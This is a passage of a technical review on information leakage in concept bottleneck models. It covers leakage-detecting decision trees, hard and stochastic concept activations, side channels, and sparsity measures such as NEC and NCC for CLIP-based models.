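1. Train a concept encoder and, separately, a decision tree that predicts the task from the true concept labels. This main tree uses no leaked information.
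2. For each leaf, collect the training examples that reach it. Replace the labels of the concepts on the path to that leaf with the encoder's soft scores, keep the true labels of the other concepts, and try to grow a further tree from that leaf.
3. Attach any new branches to the main tree.

The main tree has already stopped splitting, and the new one must keep the same minimum number of examples in each leaf. A new branch therefore indicates that soft scores separate examples that the concept labels could not. The information gain of the new split measures how much they help. If a split divides the examples s at a leaf into s₁ and s₂, the gain is

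H(Y_s) − [ (|s₁|/|s|) H(Y_s₁) + (|s₂|/|s|) H(Y_s₂) ]

where |s| is the number of examples and Y_s is the task label among them. All examples at a leaf gave the same answers on the path to it, so the gain approximates conditional leakage for that group. A leaf with equal numbers of two species has an entropy of 1 bit, for instance. If a soft score separates the species perfectly, the gain is the full 1 bit.

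One test used concepts for length, width and thickness to distinguish handwritten sixes, eights and nines. With a sequentially trained encoder, only three of the main tree's 15 leaves grew new branches. The largest information gain was 0.230 bits, from the soft score for "length: large", which raised accuracy at that leaf from 44.9% to 57.7%. With the encoder from a jointly trained model, six leaves grew new branches. At the same leaf, the information gain was 0.968 bits and accuracy reached 80.7%.

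In one CUB example with only 45 of the concepts, the main tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The added branch separated them using a leaky split, based on whether the score for a solid breast pattern was below 70%. The user can accept this rule or rely on the main tree alone, so the method lets users control leakage as well as locate it. In CUB models with more complete concept sets, the total gain from leaky splits was smaller.

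Restricting leakage in this way loses most of the accuracy that leakage could add. On the 45-concept version of CUB, the main tree identified 46.5% of the birds and the extended tree 47.4%, while a tree that used soft scores throughout identified 55.6%. The method is therefore useful for examining particular decisions, but it does not account for everything that soft scores contribute.

The trees miss leakage through any concept not already on the path to a leaf, because each new branch uses soft scores only for concepts on that path. The minimum leaf size also rules out splits that would affect only a few examples. However, the measured gain can exceed what a split achieves on new examples, because splits are selected for their performance on the training data. Merged trees also become hard to read when there are many classes, although a user can still inspect individual paths.

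### Information that bypasses the scores

CTL and ICL measure what is in the concept scores, so they are unsuited to detecting leakage in one of the models in *Measuring What Matters*, the energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM). The ECBM encodes the image once and uses this encoding both to score the concepts and to predict the label. It switches to predicting the label from the concepts only after someone intervenes.

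The benchmark applied both scores to four designs, with one training run each, using the concepts that a person would list from the training pictures. ProbCBM, the one not yet described, represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. The table lists the designs from the highest CTL to the lowest:

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
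| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM appears almost free of leakage, but before an intervention it does not use its concept scores to predict the label. The label predictor can get task information from the image encoding instead. A side channel can hide leakage in the same way. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition avoids this problem by treating any such extra route as part of the concept representation, so information passing through it also counts as leakage.

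The test with a model's own answers shows that ECBM depends on the image. On the same set of concepts, the test lowered ECBM's accuracy by 6.0 percentage points on the robots that received an intervention, although no concept changed from "present" to "absent" or the reverse. The ordinary CBM lost no accuracy in this test despite its higher CTL. Its soft scores contained extra information about the task, but its predictions did not depend on that information.

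## Making concept activations binary

Rounding concept scores to 0 or 1 has so far served as a test for leakage. A model can also round its scores every time it makes a prediction, so the label predictor receives only zeros and ones. Researchers call such a model a hard CBM.

### What a threshold removes

Almudévar and colleagues describe the rounding as a step function, which returns 1 if the soft score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Its output is computed from the score alone, so thresholding cannot add information, and it discards the input's distance from the concept boundary. In the earlier example with the score σ(2x), the scores for the inputs 0.5 and 2 both become 1, and the 0.5 bits of task leakage disappear.

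A binary activation carries at most 1 bit, so k concepts carry at most k bits. This limit is tight for a small concept set, since two binary concepts can separate only four groups of inputs. It is very loose for CUB, where the model has 112 concepts but identifying one of 200 equally common species takes only log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Eight binary activations would be enough to give every species its own code.

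Concept accuracy gives a tighter limit. A binary activation that always equals its label adds no information to it, so a hard model can leak only through its concept errors. If a concept is wrong in a fraction e of cases, its activation can add at most H(e) bits for someone who already knows the label, where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The CUB models of Koh and colleagues got about 3% of concepts wrong, which allows 0.19 bits per concept, or about 22 bits for all 112. That is much less than 112 bits, but nearly three times the number needed to identify the species.

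### Two separate safeguards

Mistakes in a binary activation can carry information about the task label. Suppose a concept is present in half of all images, the task label is 1 in half of them, and the two are independent. The encoder makes mistakes only when the concept is absent and the task label is 1, in which case it outputs "present" 20% of the time. Such images make up a quarter of the data, so the activation is 95% accurate.

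The activation is now positive for 60% of the images with task label 1 and 50% of those with task label 0. Its mutual information with the task label is

H(0.55) − ½[H(0.6) + H(0.5)] = 0.9928 − 0.9855 ≈ 0.007 bits

The true concept label alone carries no information about the task label. When the true concept label is known, the activation provides about 0.054 bits about the task label, more than it provides alone. This is because the activation is "present" for an absent concept only when the task label is 1.

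These amounts are tiny, but they add up across concepts. Given 100 concepts that are independent once the task label is fixed, a predictor could count the positive activations. The count would average about 60 when the task label is 1 and about 50 when it is 0. A cut-off between the two would predict the task label correctly about 84% of the time, compared with only 50% using the true concept labels.

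Whether a label predictor exploits this pattern depends on how it was trained. Training on the true concept labels would teach it that these concepts are irrelevant, and it would give them almost no weight. Training on the encoder's binary outputs would teach it to count them. Binary activations and a label predictor trained on true labels are therefore separate safeguards, although many papers treat them as one:

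| | Label predictor trained on true concept labels | Label predictor trained on the encoder's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Soft scores | Independent training | Sequential and joint training |
| Binary activations | The original hard CBM | Hard CBMs trained jointly |

Training on true labels seems to help even when the scores stay soft. Koh and colleagues found that corrections improved independent models, which are trained on true labels, more than sequential or joint ones. They suspected this was partly because corrections to the other models had to use percentiles of the logits. Havasi and colleagues set corrected probabilities directly to 0 or 1 and still found that independent models improved while sequential and joint ones got worse.

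This safeguard is also imperfect. If a concept matters to the task, the label predictor will give it weight, and errors in predicting that concept that happen to favour the correct label will then raise task accuracy.

### Can a hard model leak?

Parisini and colleagues write that hard CBMs cannot leak, by definition. They use "hard" only for models with both safeguards, and their argument relies on both: the encoder learns without the task, and the threshold then removes whatever else the scores contain. However, they measure leakage as the information in a prediction beyond what the true label contains. By that measure, the binary activation in the example above has a concepts-task leakage score of 0.007. Hard models therefore still need to be checked for leakage, though their own tests found scores close to zero.

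Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take. They compare the information in a concept with what people intend it to convey. Their evidence is the experiment with random hyperplanes, in which even hard concepts predicted the task better as their number grew. Parisini and colleagues would count no leakage there if the hard inputs were simply the concept labels, because the inputs would then contain no information beyond the labels.

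Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, take the broader view of leakage. They call it soft when probabilities encode the class and hard when irrelevant binary concepts do. To remedy it, they restrict which concepts can count towards each class.

Makonnen and colleagues also cite the random-concept experiment as evidence that hard concepts leak, though less than soft ones. Their own measure does not support this, because it counts only the information that predictions add to the true labels. It would be zero for the labels of any number of random concepts, and 0.054 bits for the 95%-accurate activation.

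Under the definition used here, a hard model leaks if its mistakes carry extra information. A large set of irrelevant concepts can mislead a reader just as much, but that problem comes from the choice of concepts, and no threshold will fix it.

### Drawing concepts at random

The original hard CBM, by Havasi and colleagues, has both safeguards. They train the encoder and the label predictor separately on true concept labels. To make a prediction, the model draws each concept at random instead of applying a fixed cut-off, so a concept with a score of 0.7 comes out as 1 in about 70% of draws. The label predictor gives an answer for each of M = 200 draws, and the model averages them:

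p(y|x) ≈ (1/M) Σ f(y|c⁽ᵐ⁾)

Here c⁽ᵐ⁾ is the list of zeros and ones in draw m. Sampling reflects uncertainty better than a cut-off, which treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike.

Averaging over the draws also makes the final prediction depend on the soft scores again. With a single concept and score s, the average tends towards s·f(1) + (1 − s)·f(0), which changes smoothly with s. The input's distance from the boundary therefore still affects the final probability, although no single draw records it. This does little harm if the label predictor was trained on true concept labels, because the average then only weights its predictions for "present" and "absent" by how likely each is. If the label predictor is trained on the draws instead, it can learn to use whatever information the probabilities encode. Parisini and colleagues warn that models trained jointly or sequentially on sampled concepts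 will generally leak task information unless they also apply a hard threshold.

Drawing each concept separately ignores relationships between them. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, and each has a score of 0.5. A quarter of the draws will have both and another quarter neither, and the label predictor has never seen such an animal. Havasi and colleagues solve this with an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier ones as inputs:

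p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) · p(c₂|x, c₁) · … · p(c_k|x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

Once a draw includes fur, the probability of scales falls to nearly zero.

Interventions need an extra step because a person may correct a concept that comes late in the order, after the model has drawn the others. The model therefore weights each draw by the probability that the corrected value would have had in that draw. If someone confirms that the animal has scales, draws with fur get almost no weight. Correcting a late concept can therefore change the prediction for an earlier one.

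Havasi and colleagues tested these models on the hospital records and CUB photographs described earlier:

| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: warning score right | CUB: all concepts right | CUB: species right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

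The autoregressive model slightly beat the best jointly trained soft models on the warning score and was one percentage point behind them on the species.

The gap between the hard and soft models on CUB is harder to interpret. The hard model predicted all 112 concepts correctly 20 percentage points more often than the soft independent model. The form of the activations can't explain this difference, because both encoders learn from concept labels alone and they were equally accurate on the hospital data. A more likely reason is that the hard model trained for 150 passes through the CUB data and the soft models for 60. The hard model's label predictor also had a hidden layer of 200 units, while the soft models' predictors were linear.

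The autoregressive model's advantage over the plain hard one is more convincing, though CUB probably exaggerates it. All birds of a species in CUB share the same concept labels, so the first few concepts narrow down the species and therefore the remaining labels. Predicting every concept correctly is then almost the same as identifying the species, which would explain why this model's two CUB figures are nearly equal.

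The models differed more clearly under intervention. As the researchers corrected more groups of concepts, the soft sequential and joint models quickly got worse, and they still made mistakes even when given every true concept value. The soft independent model and both hard models improved, and the autoregressive hard model did best on both datasets.

It is also slow. One training pass through the hospital data took 173 seconds, compared with 27 for the plain hard model. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that the method took 15 times as long as a plain hard model to evaluate the CUB test photographs.

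### A binary side channel and a completeness score

A hard model cannot make up for missing concepts. Havasi and colleagues therefore add a side channel of unnamed binary units, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for CUB. In training, the label predictor receives the true concept labels and the values sampled for these units. It does not receive the encoder's activations for the named concepts, so the task loss does not directly push the encoder to distort them.

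A user may want to know what the model would predict from the named concepts alone. For this purpose a small extra network learns to guess the side channel's values from the concept labels, and its guesses can replace the real values. Comparing the two kinds of prediction also gives a measure of how complete the concept set is:

completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

Completeness is the share of all available information about the task that the concept labels contain. In the earlier example with four species, "has black wings" supplies 1 of the 2 bits, so completeness is 0.5. Adding "has a red belly" raises it to 1.

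The estimate replaces each mutual information term with H(Y) plus the average log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The numerator uses the guessed side-channel values and the denominator uses the real ones, so the denominator includes only what the side channel learned. If the side channel trains badly, the denominator shrinks and the concepts look more complete than they are.

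When the researchers trained models on only some of the concept groups, the side channel raised accuracy to that of a jointly trained soft model. When they replaced the side channel with the guessed values, accuracy matched that of a hard model without a side channel. Completeness rose towards 1 as they added concept groups.

On CUB, completeness reached 1 before the true labels gave their best accuracy. This can happen because some labels describe features that the photograph does not show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. Such a label improves the prediction when a person supplies it, but an encoder cannot infer it from the image.

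Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel would make corrections less effective. Havasi and colleagues found no such loss on the hospital data, and on CUB they found one only when the model had just one or two groups of concepts. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because a hundred binary units have far more capacity than is needed to encode the species, and Verghese and colleagues later found that correcting some of the concepts could harm side-channel models with incomplete sets. Sun and colleagues regard the side channel as a sacrifice of interpretability. The completeness score at least indicates how large that sacrifice is, since a low score means that the model depends heavily on unnamed units.

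### Training through a step

A network learns by following the gradient of its loss, but the gradient of a step function is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Thresholding the concept activations therefore prevents the task loss from training the encoder. The original hard CBM avoids this problem because its encoder learns only from concept labels. Side-channel units have no labels, so they need another way to learn from the task.

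Havasi and colleagues use an estimator called REINFORCE. Let r be the probability that the label predictor gives to the correct answer after a draw z of the side-channel units. Then

∇E[r] = E[r ∇log p(z|x)]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the encoder's weights, and E averages over draws. Draws that lead to good predictions become more likely, and no gradient needs to pass back through the draw. The estimate is correct on average but tends to be noisy. They chose it because it works well for a small number of units.

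Later hard models mostly use the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax method, which sends a binary value forwards and the gradient of a smooth substitute backwards. For a concept with logit z, the method picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ((z + ln(u/(1 − u)))/τ)

The label predictor receives 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so it receives 1 with probability σ(z), just as if the binary value had been sampled directly. For the backward pass, training computes gradients as though the label predictor had received s. The temperature τ sets how closely s resembles a binary value. The gradient is approximate, but it allows the encoder and label predictor to train together.

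That convenience removes the second safeguard. The task loss again influences the encoder, so training can reinforce mistakes like those in the 95%-accurate example, and the label predictor learns from outputs that contain those mistakes.

### Stochastic hard models

Vandenhirtz and colleagues use this method in the stochastic CBM, which captures relationships between concepts without predicting them one at a time. Its encoder outputs a multivariate normal distribution over the concept logits, with a mean for each concept and a covariance matrix that describes how the logits vary together. The encoder can use the same matrix for every image or compute a new one for each. The model draws logits from this distribution, converts them into probabilities and uses these to draw binary concepts for the label predictor.

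A correction to one concept then spreads to the others. If a person changes the logit of concept 1 from μ₁ to η₁, the mean for concept 2 becomes

μ₂ + (Σ₂₁/Σ₁₁)(η₁ − μ₁)

where Σ₁₁ is the variance of the first logit and Σ₂₁ its covariance with the second. As an illustration, let the variance be 1 and the covariance between "yellow overall" and "yellow crown" be 0.8. Raising the first logit from −1 to 2 moves the second by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If it started at −0.4, it is now 2, and the corresponding probability has gone from 0.40 to 0.88.

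The label predictor receives the corrected concept as an exact 0 or 1, but the formula that updates related concepts still requires a logit as input. Using the usual 95th percentile would shift those concepts in the wrong direction if the model's own logit was already higher. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search a 99% confidence region around the model's prediction for the logit that best fits the corrected value.

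They compared five models on CUB and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for which CLIP supplied the labels of 143 concepts. Calibration error is the typical gap, in percentage points, between a concept's predicted probability and how often such predictions turn out right:

| Model | CUB: species right | CIFAR-10: class right | CUB: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM, trained jointly | 67.7% | 69.7% | 2.44 |
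| Autoregressive CBM | 69.2% | 68.9% | 2.73 |
| Stochastic CBM, one covariance matrix | 68.2% | 70.7% | 2.33 |
| Stochastic CBM, a matrix per image | 69.9% | 71.7% | 1.85 |
| CEM | 69.6% | 72.2% | 3.25 |

The differences in accuracy are small. On CIFAR-10, the CEM predicted classes most accurately despite predicting concepts least accurately, which the researchers take as a possible sign of leakage in its vectors.

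The stochastic models did best when a person corrected only a few concepts. The autoregressive model matched or overtook them only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this to the autoregressive model's label predictor, which was trained on true concept labels, unlike the label predictor in the stochastic models. Both kinds of model pass binary concepts to the label predictor, so the result suggests that the second safeguard, training on true concept labels, helps in a way that binary activations alone do not.

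A covariance matrix can also be added to a hard CBM after training. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) leaves the existing model unchanged and trains only a small module that supplies the matrix. On CUB, the only dataset tested, this raised accuracy from 67.4% to 68.4% and the area under the intervention curve, where 1 is the maximum, from 0.955 to 0.968. Training the module took 12 minutes, compared with over two hours for a full stochastic CBM. Simulating corrections during training raised the area to 0.970 but increased the training time to nearly four hours.

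The module's training loss includes the task, so the module could be another source of leakage. If it computes a separate matrix for each image, that matrix could in principle encode the task label through which concepts tend to appear together, even if each concept's own probability stayed the same. A matrix shared by all images can't do this because it contains no information about any particular image.

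### The cost in accuracy

A hard model that works as intended loses whatever accuracy came from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues measured the loss on five datasets after deliberately leaving out factors that matter to the task. In MPI3D and Shapes3D, two sets of images of simple objects, the task was to name the object's shape, and the omitted factors included its horizontal position and the colours of the walls and floor, respectively:

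| Dataset | Ordinary CBM | Autoregressive CBM | Stochastic CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 29.7% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 68.9% | 62.3% |
| CUB | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 91.1% | 89.9% | 91.8% |

All three models predicted every concept correctly on the first two datasets, so their binary activations were identical to the concept labels and could not leak information. The fall of 70 points or more shows how much of the ordinary model's accuracy came from information outside the concepts. Accuracy fell far less on the other datasets. On AwA2, 20 of the 85 animal attributes were almost enough to predict the class.

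The encoders of the hard models retained the extra information. Almudévar and colleagues also estimated how much the values before the threshold revealed about the omitted factors beyond what the concept labels did. On MPI3D, these values removed 28.2% of the uncertainty about those factors in the autoregressive model and 24.3% in the stochastic one, compared with 28.1% in the ordinary CBM. The threshold keeps this information from the label predictor, but a user shown "black wings: 0.93" would still see a number that contains it.

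### Losing doubt along with distance

A threshold also discards legitimate uncertainty. On the OverlappingBlobs dataset, where uncertainty about the concept is evidence about the task, a hard model can only guess. Lockhart and colleagues try to preserve this uncertainty while removing information about distance, using Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing so after training and runs the same input through the network many times, so each run uses a slightly different network.

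The method thresholds the score in every run before averaging the zeros and ones, and this order matters. Far from the boundary, all the runs give the same value, so the average is exactly 0 or 1 whatever the distance, while near the boundary their values differ and the average falls in between. Drawing binary concepts at random from a single soft score would not have this effect, because the average of many draws is the soft score again.

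| Dataset | Hard | Dropout, threshold then average | Dropout, average soft scores | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 49.5% | 49.7% | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| OverlappingBlobs | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| AmbiguousBlobs | 48.6% | 59.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Digits without threes and fours | 50.5% | 50.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% |

The method removed the unwanted accuracy on Blobs and the digits, where the concept label is useless and the concept is rarely ambiguous. It also recovered most of the useful accuracy on OverlappingBlobs. Averaging soft scores over the runs barely reduced the leakage.

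The results on AmbiguousBlobs are less encouraging. Both clusters with task label 1 lie close to the boundary, one on each side, and overlap only slightly. Thresholded dropout reached 59.5% accuracy, ten points above guessing, while soft scores were almost perfect. The dropout runs probably disagree only about the few points in the overlap, so their average doesn't identify points that are close to the boundary but clearly on one side. Lockhart and colleagues tested the method on toy data and handwritten digits, with one small type of encoder, so their results don't show how often dropout runs would disagree in a large image network.

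### Concepts with more than two values

Many concepts have more than two possible values, so a hard CBM usually splits a concept such as wing colour into one binary concept per colour. With ten colours, the label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, but ten binary activations can carry up to 10 bits. Only ten of their 1,024 combinations describe a wing with exactly one colour, and the model can use the others to encode unlabelled information.

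Splitting a concept into separate yes-or-no scores also causes ordinary classification errors. In a small experiment with four classes of unequal size arranged in a spiral, Almudévar and colleagues found that such scores favoured the most common class and were often close to 1 for several classes at once. In those cases, applying a threshold would give the concept more than one value.

Graded concepts need cut-offs to become binary. For their hospital task, Havasi and colleagues divide vital signs into bands such as "mild fever" and "severe fever". This suits the task because the warning score adds a fixed number of points for each band. If a task depended on the exact temperature, the bands would discard the differences within them. Narrower bands would preserve more of this detail, but they would also mean more concepts to label and more bits through which information could leak. Vandenhirtz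 and colleagues leave continuous concepts to future work.

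## Limiting how many concepts each decision uses

A threshold limits how much information a single concept can carry. Another approach keeps the scores continuous but limits how many of them the label predictor can use. It suits models that score concepts with CLIP, because these models often have hundreds or thousands of concepts and no human concept labels to measure leakage against.

### Undoing a projection

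In these models, a pretrained network turns the image into an embedding, a list z of n numbers. Each concept score is a weighted sum of those numbers, so the K scores are s = W_c z, where W_c is a K × n matrix. A linear label predictor then computes a total for each class, W_F s + b.

Suppose a linear classifier that receives the embedding directly would compute Wz + b. If W_c has n independent rows, which requires K to be at least n, there is a matrix W_c⁺ for which W_c⁺W_c is the identity. The label predictor can then use the weights W_F = W W_c⁺, so that

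W_F W_c z = W W_c⁺ W_c z = W z

The model now gives exactly the same answers as the original classifier, whatever the concepts are called.

Suppose the embedding is (z₁, z₂) and the original classifier answers "crow" when z₁ + 2z₂ is positive. Two meaningless concepts, "Tuesday" and "gravity", have the scores 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Subtracting the second from the first gives z₁ + 2z₂, so a label predictor with weights of 1 and −1 reproduces the classifier exactly. Neither score is enough alone. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and have equal variance, the "Tuesday" score explains 64% of the variance in z₁ + 2z₂ and the "gravity" score explains 10%.

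Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem. Their linear models scored over 85% on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, both with random strings of letters as concepts and with terms from Roman law. A linear classifier on the embedding itself reached 91.3%. They write that such a model's behaviour does not depend on the concept set at all, which is strictly true only if the concept scores preserve every direction in the embedding that the classifier needs.

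Their remedy is to put a nonlinear function inside the concept encoder, so that the encoder and label predictor no longer merge into one linear classifier. The choice of concepts then matters, since using irrelevant ones lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points, from 85.5% to about 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so a great deal of unlabelled information still gets through.

### Random words as concepts

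Experiments with random hyperplanes in 2021 had already shown that meaningless concepts can be useful. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in models whose concepts come from a language model. They compared bird attributes written by GPT-3 with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. CLIP scored every CUB photograph against each phrase, and a linear predictor learned to identify the species from the scores.

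Random phrases did as well as the GPT-3 attributes when the number of concepts was 512, the same as the number of dimensions in the embedding. Using 256 concepts made little difference, but with 64 the accuracy of random phrases fell sharply. Yan and colleagues suggest that CLIP places random phrases at nearly right angles to one another, so that 512 of them preserve the whole embedding. In principle, the directions only have to be linearly independent to preserve it, but nearly parallel directions require large weights of opposite sign, which are hard to learn.

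Large sets of phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" lost information that random phrases kept, because the embeddings of such phrases are similar. In small numbers, these phrases did better than random ones because they were related to birds.

These results led Yan and colleagues to search for small sets of attributes. Their method learns K vectors that help classify the images, then replaces each with the nearest attribute in a large pool. With 32 attributes, it identified 60.3% of the birds, compared with 40.6% when the attributes were drawn at random from the pool. But the search favours vectors that separate species, whether or not the attached words explain the separation. When the pool contained attributes written for the classes of ImageNet, a general photograph collection, accuracy on CUB was 60.4%. This is a reason not to treat accuracy with a short list as evidence that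 the scores measure what the words describe, though it doesn't prove that the words are irrelevant, because ImageNet includes many birds.

### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how quickly an untrained concept layer becomes useful. They fill W_c with random numbers from a normal distribution and ask how well a linear predictor on the K resulting scores can imitate a classifier w·z + b on the embedding. The expected squared error of the best imitation satisfies

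E(K) ≤ λ_max (1 − K/n) ‖w‖² if K < n, and E(K) = 0 if K ≥ n

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the embedding in any direction. K random directions span a K-dimensional subspace, and the predictor can reproduce the part of w inside it exactly. On average, that part accounts for a share K/n of the squared length of w. The part outside the subspace has an expected squared length of (1 − K/n)‖w‖², and multiplying this value by λ_max bounds the error that part can cause.

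The bound falls linearly with K and reaches zero at K = n. Accuracy can level off at a much smaller K, since a classifier only has to rank the right class first, even if the class totals are inexact. This fits the small loss from halving the number of random phrases.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

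NEC = (number of non-zero weights in W_F) / (number of classes)

A model with 200 classes and 1,000 non-zero weights has a number of effective concepts (NEC) of 5, because each class uses five non-zero weights on average. To reach a chosen NEC, the label predictor is trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty is relaxed step by step until the NEC is close to the target, and then the smallest remaining weights are deleted.

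Their own model, VLG-CBM, gets its concept labels from an object detector. A language model lists visual features for each class, the detector looks for them in the training images, and the encoder learns from what the detector finds. The table compares it with an untrained concept layer and a label-free CBM, all at an NEC of 5:

| Dataset and pretrained network | Untrained layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
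|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In most rows, the limit separates trained concepts from random ones, as intended. In the last row, however, an untrained layer identified 68.9% of the birds with five concepts per species, well ahead of the label-free CBM. The ResNet-18 network had already learned to recognise these species, so its embedding was arranged by species before the concept layer was applied.

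The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the total number of scores, not the number per class. With an NEC of 5, the classifier can use a different five of the 512 random scores for each species. By a rough calculation, five random directions in 512 dimensions capture about 1% of the squared length of a given vector, but the best five of 512 random directions capture about 8%. If the species are far apart in the embedding, that may be enough to tell them apart.

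The way VLG-CBM labels concepts may also explain its accuracy. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that VLG-CBM's detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes to which the language model assigned it. A concept assigned to only one species can therefore be marked as present only in photographs of that species, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species.

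One test on CUB replaced every concept with a nonsense phrase such as "bird pizza". VLG-CBM still came close to the original network's accuracy, even when one or two concepts accounted for nearly all of each class total. When the detector instead looked for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and nonsense concepts. Strictly limiting the number of concepts therefore doesn't prevent leakage if the concept labels themselves contain the class.

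### Counting contributions instead of weights

With few classes, a low NEC also limits the total number of concepts a model can use. A model with three classes and an NEC of 5 can use at most 15 concepts, although images of a single class may vary widely. ImageNet's pineapple images, for example, include both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field.

De Santis and colleagues instead count the concepts that contribute to each decision. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight, u_k = |s_k w_k|. For each image and class, they find the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least a share τ of the total, with τ set to 0.95. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average of this number over all images and classes.

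Suppose five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a class. The first two supply 90% of the total and the first three 96%, so three concepts count as contributing, although all five have non-zero weights. A model's NCC can't exceed its NEC, so a limit of 5 contributing concepts is looser than a limit of 5 effective ones.

The remaining 5% can still decide the answer, because a prediction depends on the difference between class totals. If "a stove" adds 10 to both "frying" and "cooking", and a minor concept adds 0.3 to "frying" only, the stove supplies over 95% of each total but the minor concept puts "frying" ahead. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*. Their model correctly labelled a photograph "frying", with "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven" among the largest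 contributions. The prediction had 332 non-zero contributions, and the smallest 307 together weighed about as much as the top eight. Using only the top 25 changed the answer to "cooking".

Srivastava and colleagues measured how often predictions on CUB change when only the five largest weights for each class are kept. The prediction changed for 49% of the photographs in the label-free CBM and for 81% in LaBo, which selects its concepts from a large pool written by a language model. It changed for 0.12% in VLG-CBM, but they had already trained that model to use about five concepts per class, so there was little left to remove.

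De Santis and colleagues also propose a new model, M-CBM, which takes its concepts from the features a trained network already uses. At an NCC of 5, it identified 73.7% of the CUB birds, compared with 69.1% for the version of VLG-CBM that checks every image for every concept and 76.7% for the original network. Nonsense phrases did clearly worse than real concepts at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the difference largely disappeared from about 10 upwards. De Santis and colleagues conclude that NCC controls the trade-off between accuracy and leakage but cannot eliminate leakage, since nonsense phrases did much better than chance even at strict limits.

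### Sparse weights, sparse activations and gates

The word "sparse" covers several different restrictions in this literature:

| Restriction | Which concepts count | What the label predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | The same few for a given class, in every image | Continuous scores |
| Sparse activations | A few per image, varying from image to image | Continuous strengths of the active concepts |
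| On-off gates | Those that are switched on | Only 0 or 1 for each concept |

Only gates remove the magnitude of a score. The earlier example with the score σ(2x) had a single concept and still leaked 0.5 bits, so a model can leak information even with an NEC of 1.

Sparse autoencoders show how much a few continuous activations can hold. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce an embedding from a hidden layer, while a penalty keeps most of the hidden units at zero. Researchers use them because the individual units often respond to something recognisable. De Santis and colleagues trained one on each of three networks to find concepts for M-CBM:

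| Dataset | Hidden units | Average number active per image | Share of the network's accuracy preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 512 | 7.7 | 98.4% |
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 512 | 17.1 | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 8,192 | 39.2 | 96.7% |

On CUB, fewer than eight active units per photograph preserved nearly all the information the network needed to identify the bird. Autoencoders are designed to preserve information, so this is not leakage in itself. It becomes leakage if someone names a unit "hooked beak" and the unit's activation also varies with species among birds that all have hooked beaks.

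M-CBM trains a new concept encoder instead of using these units as its bottleneck. De Santis and colleagues regard a unit's name as only a hypothesis about what the unit does. They use a multimodal language model to suggest names and to label up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not, then train the encoder on those labels. The new scores are tied more closely to the names, but the label predictor receives them as logits, which still reflect distance from the concept boundary.

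Replacing the strengths with gates would remove the magnitudes but not the pattern of active units. There are about 2.9 × 10¹¹ ways to choose 5 units out of 512, so the choice alone can carry up to 38 bits, five times what is needed to identify one of 200 species. The most informative test would be to train the same sparse model with and without magnitudes and compare the two on meaningless concepts. Tong and colleagues propose a partial step towards gates, which keeps only the k strongest concepts in each image and puts their values on a coarser scale.

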